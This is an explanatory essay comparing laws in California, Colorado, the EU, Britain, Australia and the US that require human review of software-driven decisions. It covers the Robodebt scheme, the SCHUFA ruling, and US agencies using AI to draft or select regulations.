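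National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and labels an employee a chronic absentee. A reviewer checks her personnel file and finds that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't dismiss her based on that label.

The reviewer in this example succeeds by looking at something the software had not considered, which SB 947 allows but doesn't require. The text lets a reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reported that the reviewer must supply separate evidence. A manager could therefore look at the timecards, see the absences and confirm the software's mistaken conclusion. The text also doesn't require the reviewer to have any training, authority to refuse or minimum time.

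When the employer tells the worker about the decision, it must also give her written notice that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed and corroborated the result. She can then ask for a description of her data. This law gives her no right to advance notice, a delay or a second decision. The required statement about human review may even discourage her from complaining, regardless of how long the manager spent on the case.

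Legislators weakened the bill as it progressed. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they removed workers' right to sue, replaced the 12 months of data with a description and dropped the rules on "deactivation", the removal of a gig worker from an app. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees. If a proper review costs $50, the civil penalty alone would outweigh the savings from skipping reviews only if an employer expected to be caught more than one time in ten. The possible damages and fees lower that threshold.

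Once an enforcer shows that an employer used software for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law does not define "primarily". An employer might therefore avoid both the corroboration and the notice by claiming that a supervisor always weighs the score alongside other things.

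### Colorado's review on request

Colorado defines human review more carefully but provides it later. On May 14, 2026, the state replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with a narrower one, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it. The law covers important decisions that software "materially influences", including those about employees and job applicants.

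If such a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the software's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review". Lathrop GPM, a law firm, summarises what the law demands of the reviewer:

- training, and authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consideration of the relevant primary evidence
- enough information to understand what the software's output is for, its limitations and the main factors behind it
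- no defaulting to the output

This covers nearly everything that nominal approval lacks, except time. The company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so the right itself allows for the employers' argument about cost. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, also criticises the law for exempting many industries and allowing only the attorney general to enforce it. Draft rules published in August 2026 would strengthen the reviewer's independence, according to the employment law firm Ogletree (2026). The attorney general's office will hold a hearing on the rules on October 26.

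| | California SB 1120 | California SB 947 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refusing or changing care on medical grounds | Discipline or dismissal | Important decisions, including hiring |
| When a person must review it | Before every refusal | Before the employer acts, if it relies primarily on software | Afterwards, on request, if commercially reasonable |
| What the reviewer considers | Treating doctor's recommendation, medical history, individual circumstances | The software's data or other supporting information | Relevant primary evidence |
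| Deadline | 72 hours, five business days or 30 days | None for the review | 30 days for the explanation |
| Minimum time for review | None | None | None in the definition of review |

A review after the decision can still restore a dismissed worker's job or pay, but it may help a rejected applicant much less, because the company can hire somebody else before the explanation arrives. A short period for objections before the employer fills the post may be a better compromise than a month's wait for every vacancy, which would be unfair to the successful applicant and expensive for the employer.

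California generally requires an employer with a workplace of 75 or more people to give 60 days' written notice before laying off 50 or more of them within a month. Another law Newsom signed in 2026 requires employers to disclose in the notice if automation is the cause. The 60 days give workers time to look for other jobs. A worker whom software has singled out for dismissal needs that time just as much, but SB 947 allows her employer to dismiss her as soon as a manager has corroborated the software's result.

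## European rights to human intervention

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives workers some protection against dismissal by software alone. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right is much broader than the American laws on insurance and employment, because it applies to lenders, landlords, employers and most public agencies, though a separate directive covers the police. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and replaced a 1995 directive that contained a similar right.

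### What counts as solely automated

The preamble to the GDPR gives two examples of fully automated decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Article 22 doesn't apply once a person takes a real part in the decision, so organisations have an incentive to add a person who simply approves the automated result. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this with 2018 guidance saying that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

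Four drivers relied on this distinction after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and the company deactivated their accounts. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in such decisions. Netzpolitik's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) describes a related case in which six drivers used the GDPR's right of access to find out how Uber's systems affected their work. Without such information, a driver would struggle to show that a reviewer had merely approved the system's decision.

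Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards.

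Normally, a person has to take part before the decision is made. Under these exceptions, software can refuse a loan with immediate effect, and the applicant then has to ask for a review. The GDPR generally gives the organisation a month to respond, and by then someone else may have bought the home the applicant wanted. This is closer to Colorado's review on request than to a mandatory pause.

### When a credit score is the decision

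SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

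Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that it was if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. No one disputed that software alone produced the score. The effect on the applicant was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks turned down almost every consumer whose score was too low.

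The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its scoring to the applicant. The bank might have to, but it generally wouldn't have the information, so the applicant could be left without an explanation she was entitled to.

As a result, the law prohibits this kind of scoring unless one of the exceptions applies, even if nobody complains. The lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties fall on both the credit agency and the lender. A bank can no longer keep the score outside Article 22 just by having a clerk sign each refusal, because the test is how heavily the bank relies on the score.

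The judgment sets no threshold for how strongly a lender must draw on a score. A bank that rejects 95 percent of low scorers probably draws strongly on it, but it is less clear whether one that rejects 60 percent does. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. Another court with different evidence could reach a different result.

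It is also unclear what human intervention at SCHUFA would achieve. An employee there can remove a debt recorded against the wrong person, but can't lend OQ the money or consider a new job that only the bank knows about.

### Reform in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22's general ban on important decisions by software alone with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow them. A British lender can now refuse an ordinary loan automatically without showing that automation was necessary for the contract. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain tightly restricted.

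The new British text is clearer about nominal approval. A decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* sets out. A clerk who signs every decision in line with the score would probably not count. The clearer definition matters less than it would have under the old law, because a solely automated decision is now usually legal. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of decision do or do not have meaningful human involvement, so they could settle whether a thirty-second signature is enough.

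The EU has not amended Article 22, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have let an organisation use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A reasonable argument for the change is that a person can almost always assess a loan application, so a strict reading of "necessary" would leave the exception covering almost nothing. But the Commission's wording would also let companies claim that automation is necessary when it is only convenient. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argued that the change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

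In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has also agreed a position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains. In mid-November, Parliament was still discussing the proposal.

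The Commission's proposal would also give employers more grounds to resist requests for personal data, for example when a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. The European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed rules to four past cases, including those against Uber, and, according to Netzpolitik, concluded that workers would find automated decisions harder to challenge.

### Software that a person can overrule

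Article 22 of the GDPR mainly concerns decisions made without human involvement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also covers software that advises a human decision-maker. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education and the courts. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

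Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Bauer (2026) emphasises in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the legal test is whether the person can overrule the system, so being present is not enough. Article 14 sets no minimum time for the review.

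It is hard to see how a designer could ensure that a reviewer stays alert. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto complain that Article 14 assumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the people who must monitor, interpret and stop these systems.

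The Act also gives little guidance on how people and systems should divide the work. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, criticise Articles 14 and 22 for this, and classify systems by how much a person's input can change the result. A driver using a route planner might accept or reject a single route, choose from several at the end, or answer questions throughout the search. They call the accept-or-reject version "trivial monitoring" and think it is especially vulnerable to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage. They prefer involvement throughout, but concede that this makes responsibility for the result harder to assign.

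### Two people and a face match

The AI Act's most specific requirement for human review applies to remote biometric identification, in which software compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, typically from a distance. Under Article 14(5), the organisation using the software may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

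Suppose a football club has legal permission to use cameras to look for banned fans. The software matches a man at the gate to a photograph on the banned list. One trained employee compares the two pictures and confirms the match, and then a second employee compares them. If the second employee disagrees, the club can't turn the man away on the basis of the software's match.

Now suppose that 20,000 people come to the game, ten of whom are banned. The software finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 20 other people. Each reviewer confirms 95 percent of correct matches and, by mistake, 20 percent of wrong ones. On average, the results would be:

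| Check | Banned fans stopped | Other people turned away |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8.6 | 4 |
| Two reviewers who judge independently | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| A second reviewer who always agrees with the first | 8.6 | 4 |

These figures are invented. Real reviewers would probably fall somewhere between the last two rows, because they look at the same pair of photographs and a lookalike who fools one may well fool the other. The club could at least hide the first reviewer's answer from the second. The preamble to the AI Act says that the person operating the system can be one of the two reviewers, that the checks should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it may be enough for the system to log them automatically. A log could show that two people clicked "confirm" without showing that either had looked carefully.

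The reviewers can only stop the process, which Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. This is less of a weakness here than in a benefits office, because the harm comes from acting on a wrong match, which stopping prevents. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only compares a traveller with her own passport photograph, because the gate isn't identifying an unknown person.

Police, migration, border and asylum authorities don't need the second person if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. In a country with such a law, a detective could run a face from a shop's security footage through a database and follow up the match after one officer confirmed it. Article 26 would still forbid the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects, presumably including an arrest, based solely on the match. They would need other evidence, such as a witness or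 the suspect's phone records.

The exception is understandable for a border post with one officer on the night shift. But a mistaken match could do far more harm to a suspect than to a football fan, so a police force with enough staff has good reason to use two reviewers even where the law doesn't require it.

### The postponement to December 2027

The football club doesn't have to follow any of this yet. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and biometric identification were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explained that the EU separated the AI part of the Digital Omnibus from the rest to move the deadline in time. The amending law took effect on July 27 and postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, will begin on August 2, 2028.

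One argument for waiting is that the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were late, and a small company that redesigned its software before they appeared might have had to do so again afterwards. A broader argument, about competitiveness, is that the complexity of European regulation has grown faster than its usefulness. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* traces this argument to Mario Draghi's report on the European economy.

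When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an organisation using a high-risk system would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight. At an assumed €40 an hour, this pays for 125 to 200 hours. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a year, a reviewer has 45 to 72 seconds for each. The estimate is plausible for a company that hires a few hundred people a year, but an agency with a large caseload could stay within it only by reviewing very quickly or checking a sample.

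The Commission's more recent figure of up to €5 billion in administrative savings by 2029 covers the whole Omnibus package, so it doesn't show how much, if any, would come from oversight. Netzpolitik notes that the Commission did no impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus.

Opponents don't accept that fewer rules make Europe more competitive. Berjon, writing about the data part of the package, argues that businesses invest when rules are clear and enforcement is predictable. Postponing a deadline six days before it arrives makes enforcement unpredictable, and companies that prepared on time have paid for safeguards that their competitors can put off for another 16 months. In an interview about the whole package, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi told the French technology site Clubic that the Commission never really showed that the laws, rather than poor enforcement, caused the problems.

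The delay matters most where a person is involved in the decision but does little. Article 22 still protects a job applicant rejected by software alone. But if a recruiter glances at the software's ranking before rejecting her, Article 22 may not apply, and Article 14 is not yet in effect.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Even after December 2027, the new duties may protect fewer people than legislators hope. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world, 23 of which were laws or bills. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests they cannot.

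He also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems seem legitimate. Suppose a council wants software that predicts which children are at risk of neglect, but the software is often wrong. The council could hardly defend letting the software decide alone, but it may win approval for the purchase by promising that a social worker will make every final decision. When something goes wrong, the council and the vendor can blame the social worker.

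If Green is right, nominal oversight is worse than a waste of money, because it leads governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. This is plausible but hard to measure, because a researcher would have to find out which systems a government would have rejected if it could not have promised a human reviewer.

Green would allow government agencies to use algorithms, but not to let software decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. An agency should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a human reviewer. The agency would then have to publish its justification and wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm.

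This moves the mandatory pause from the individual case to the decision to adopt the system. The public and its representatives then have time to ask whether the software should exist, which a clerk reviewing a single case cannot do.

Requiring approval before software is used leads to more errors when the software is more accurate than officials. Suppose officials get 5 percent of 10,000 monthly decisions wrong. If the software would get 3 percent wrong, a six-month approval process results in 1,200 additional errors. If it would get 8 percent wrong, the same delay prevents 1,800. The agency may not know which is true until somebody has tested the software, which is a good reason to require the evidence first.

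Approval by elected representatives can also be nominal, since councillors may vote for a 200-page report that they haven't read. But they have only one system to consider rather than thousands of files, and voters can remove them. Under the AI Act, public bodies will have to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights, describe the human oversight of those systems and notify a regulator, but they will not need the public's approval.

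### Conditions for oversight, and how to prove them

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism but thinks oversight can work under the right conditions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists four, drawn from research by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a way to override the system, the information to judge its output, real freedom to disagree, and intentions that fit the job. The last condition matters because a loan officer who cares mainly about the bank's profit may be able to correct an unfair interest rate but not want to.

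Poland's employment offices failed on several of these points. Between 2014 and 2019 they used software to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

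The EDPS also wants operators to have enough time, and notes that how much they need depends on the task. Checking that a photograph shows somebody driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. A single minimum decision window would be too long for the first task or too short for the second. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the process is automated, much like the CJEU's reasoning about SCHUFA.

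This only partly answers Green, since the EDPS agrees that human oversight can't make up for a defective system. An agency could also appear to meet the conditions on paper. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, uses a mathematical model to explain why this is weak evidence of effective oversight. A regulator can see that a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could still catch a serious mistake. That ability also fades when the software works well.

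In the model, a company can prove that it has kept this skill only by promising to pay if the work fails. To compensate a client fully, the promise must satisfy:

L ≥ v / θ

Here L is the promised payment, v is the value of the job and θ is the chance that the client can prove a failure. If the job is worth €100,000 and the client can prove half of all failures, the company has to promise at least €200,000. If the client checks the work with the same underlying AI model that produced it, the check may miss the same mistakes. If θ fell to 40 percent as a result, the company would have to promise at least €250,000.

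Courts may refuse to enforce a promised payment far above the client's actual loss. They might enforce it if they recognised that clients have a legitimate interest in a working human backup. In Bauer's model, however, courts recognise that interest only once such promises work in the market, and the promises can't work while courts limit payments to the actual loss. Clients then have only training certificates to rely on, which a company with a nominal overseer can also produce.

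Bauer calibrated the model's main values rather than estimating them from market data. He also knows of no court that has recognised the interest. The model fits citizens much less well than businesses that can negotiate a contract. A benefits claimant can't demand a €200,000 guarantee from the welfare office or take her claim to a competitor. A public agency could instead test its reviewers with planted errors and publish the share they catch. Under Green's procedure, a legislature could require a pilot with such a test before approving the software, and withdraw approval if the share later fell.

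## Australia's automated welfare debts and American regulations drafted with AI

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits without first checking whether they owed anything. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, condemned the scheme, known as Robodebt, in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the commission's account of how software replaced a slow check by staff. Officials did not use the time before a debt took effect to check it, so recipients had to do so themselves. American agencies, some of which now use AI to write regulations, must also give the public time to object.

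### The check that Robodebt removed

Australia's benefits agency had compared its records with tax office data for years. When the income an employer reported didn't match what the recipient had declared, officers treated the mismatch as a reason to look further. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the most likely overpayments. Before the agency could claim a debt, an officer had to read the file, contact the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, require the employer to supply detailed pay records.

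In 2015 the Australian government planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate, pursuing them would have taken 43 years. The new process ran mostly online, with as few staff as possible. It showed recipients the income their employers had reported and asked them to explain any difference. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the figure, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

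But Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, when she has no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150.

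| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$125 |

The software would calculate that the agency had overpaid her by A$425 in each of the last 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total. Robodebt could add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,077.50. Yet she had declared her income correctly and received the amount the law allowed.

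Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but not for people whose work stops or varies during the year, who are often the people who need benefits.

### Time to object and no good way to use it

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients contacted the agency. The rest included people who had moved or stopped checking their online accounts years earlier. Staff designing the system left the compliance section's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients had to account for wages from up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

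Replying could also make things worse, because some people logged on and confirmed the annual figure, which was correct, without being warned that the software would then average it. By January 27, 2017, the agency had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the first online version. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so even a careful recipient could not find the mistake.

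A formal pause in debt collection didn't always work either. barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces a Senate report describing a woman with a brain injury who had asked a tribunal to review her debt. The agency was supposed to pause collection during the review and confirmed that the pause was on her record, but it failed. The report gives her case as an example of staff being unable to override automated processes.

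The royal commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman later quoted that passage in a report on automated benefit cancellations. The finding seems right, but a rule requiring a human to approve each debt could still have produced the same false debts. In 2015 the agency also ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's total if nobody replied. Officers under the older system protected people because they had to find out what someone had earned, and could make the employer tell them.

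The old check also limited how many people the agency could pursue, much as expensive reviews once discouraged Cigna from denying cheap tests. In November 2016 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, praised the removal of this limit. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, he announced that the new system was starting 20,000 interventions a week instead of 20,000 a year. But the royal commission thought the manual reviews had probably already found most of the money overpaid in the years they covered. If so, much of the extra work went into smaller discrepancies, many of which were not overpayments.

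### A law that ministers did not ask for

Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A February 2015 briefing to ministers said the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on February 20 and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. Eleven days later, a draft proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

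A bill to allow averaging would have changed the basis of people's entitlement to benefits years after the fact. The royal commission was certain that it would have met opposition in parliament and among the public. Parliamentary debate would probably have helped more than any minimum time for reviewing individual files, because somebody could have worked through an example like the one above and asked why the woman owed A$5,525. The episode also illustrates Scheuerman's concern that speed favours the executive over the legislature.

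By early 2017 newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts, including some about people who first learned of theirs from a debt collector. Ministers defended the scheme for almost three more years. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the affected debts to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, AAP reports.

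### What the scheme was meant to save and what it cost

The 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. AAP puts the expected savings at A$4.7 billion, probably because the government later extended the scheme to more years of past income. The scheme actually saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and unwind. The royal commission's report put the net loss at about A$565 million, a figure the minister Bill Shorten quotes in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

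That loss does not include the latest compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on June 23, 2026, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. These payments push the net loss past A$1 billion. The government distributed about A$112 million in compensation under the first settlement in 2022. That settlement covered 400,000 people, according to RNZ (2025), so the average payment was A$280.

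The number of victims depends on what is counted. The government unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to AAP. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

Refunds could not undo all of the harm. The royal commission found that Robodebt had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides, The Sun (Malaysia) reports. Compensation is also slow. The lawyers administering the new settlement expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028. Some of the people wronged will have waited more than a decade for a full remedy, although the agency could claim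 a debt from them within weeks.

### What Australia has legislated since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, and a body to audit the systems. It also recommended a mandatory pause, under which the agency should not begin or continue collecting a debt while somebody is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows this. The pause lasts until the dispute ends, so if the review is slow, the government waits for its money rather than the claimant. The government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, in November 2023, according to Services Australia.

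Three years later, Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Attorney-General's Department finished a public consultation in January 2025, but by November 2026 it had not said when it would publish a draft framework, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments and would require risk assessments and explanations. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November.

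Parliament has moved faster to permit automation. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* explains that these include exercising discretion and forming a judgment. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that automated decisions under the scheme would become harder to review. The bill passed in August. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, reports that dozens of politicians were absent for the vote, and giving a legislature time to decide does little for legitimacy when its members are absent.

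In aged care, assessors still visit older people and record their needs, but since November 2025 software has decided the level of support. Assessors have the time and information to find a mistake, but they cannot override the software. By July 2026 a Senate inquiry had heard of 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to make the software support professional judgment instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not yet agreed.

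Many Australians would also struggle to find out whether software had made a decision about them. The country's information commissioner examined 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

### How long an American regulation has to wait

American agencies write regulations under powers that Congress gives them, and these regulations have the force of law. Because the officials who write them are unelected, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gives the public a say in the rules. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments, considers them and publishes the final rule with its reasons. The Act sets no minimum length for the comment period, but agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days.

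The final rule then cannot take effect for at least 30 days, so that people can prepare to comply. A major rule, usually one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, generally cannot take effect for 60 days under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. This also gives Congress time to consider overturning it.

An agency can skip the comments, the wait or both if it has "good cause", such as an unsafe aircraft part that needs immediate attention. The agency has to explain its reasons, and a court can reject them. The 30-day wait also doesn't apply to a rule that relieves a restriction, so an agency that has considered the comments can often repeal a burden on business immediately, even if other people relied on the old rule for protection.

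In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, and to skip public comment where the good cause exception allowed it. This is hard to reconcile with the exception's usual purpose, because people often disagree about whether a regulation is unlawful, and a comment period lets them explain why.

### Software that chose regulations to repeal

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk led until May 2025, built software to find regulations for agencies to repeal. According to a July 2025 *Washington Post* report, excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, the tool was to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and mark roughly half of them for removal, and DOGE hoped to finish by January 2026. A White House spokesperson said the administration was exploring "all options", according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes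 deep reg cuts with help from AI*.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was a test case. According to documents described in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a tool called SweetREX was meant to recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each regulation. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. DOGE told staff that they would stay in control throughout.

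The process nominally kept a human in the loop, but the instructions favoured deletion. It was "the default case", and officials who disagreed were asked to record their reasons in a spreadsheet, while those who agreed apparently had nothing to write. With 500 regulations to review before a deadline, a tired official would find it much easier to delete one than to save it. In the experiments described earlier, people often followed a wrong recommendation when they saw it first, even though nobody had asked them to justify disagreeing.

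Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that the tool looked for, among other things, rules that imposed costs on private companies or limited innovation. A rule requiring smoke alarms in rented homes imposes a cost on landlords, but judging whether it is a good rule also requires weighing the harm it prevents.

HUD said the software should add to its staff's judgment and not replace it, according to The Daily Beast. One employee said the software had made several errors, including wrongly treating some wording as going beyond what a statute allowed. It isn't known whether HUD repealed anything on SweetREX's advice, and the department didn't answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had used the tool. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the expected flood of repeals had not reached White House reviewers that autumn.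 DOGE may have been wrong to think writing was the main obstacle.

### A draft in twenty minutes

In December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the presenter expected the AI to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. "We want good enough," Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues, according to notes of the meeting. He said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

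In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule but, one employee recalled, lacked the text that would go into the code of regulations. Another employee gathered that the staff's future job would be to proofread. Their review could easily become nominal approval, because a proofreader can catch a wrong date without knowing the subject well enough to notice that a draft omits a necessary exception for small aircraft. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers.

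Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. Four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no wider plan to use AI this way, and one said the department's claim to be leading the government was marketing. An employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

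The Act's waiting periods don't limit how quickly an agency writes a proposal. Zerzan's 30 days would end before the public saw anything, so his plan would leave the comment period intact but shorten the time officials have to think. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that writing a regulation is often long and intensive work. Some of that time is wasted, but engineers also use it to discover that an idea won't work. If they no longer do this, the public will have to find the mistakes during the comment period.

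### Whether comments still count

Zerzan also told the meeting that the department was "flooding the zone". Suppose a small charity has two lawyers, and each needs a week to study a proposal and write a useful comment, so they can respond to 16 proposals during an eight-week comment period. If AI helps the agencies they follow publish 100 proposals at once, 84 will get no comment from the charity, even though each is open for the full eight weeks. In Susser's terms, the law protects the duration of decisions but does not limit their frequency. Congress could require longer comment periods when an agency has many proposals open, which would at least give agencies a reason to publish the important ones first.

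The charity can use AI too, which may let it read and answer far more proposals. But an industry group can also use AI to submit 50,000 letters under different names. Fake public comments were a problem before modern chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake, and that one college student had used software to produce over 7 million of them.

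Agencies have good reasons to want help sorting public comments. By August 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using AI to judge whether each commenter supported, opposed or was neutral about a proposal, according to Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Department of Transportation was using it to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The department can therefore use software both to write a rule and to summarise the comments on it.

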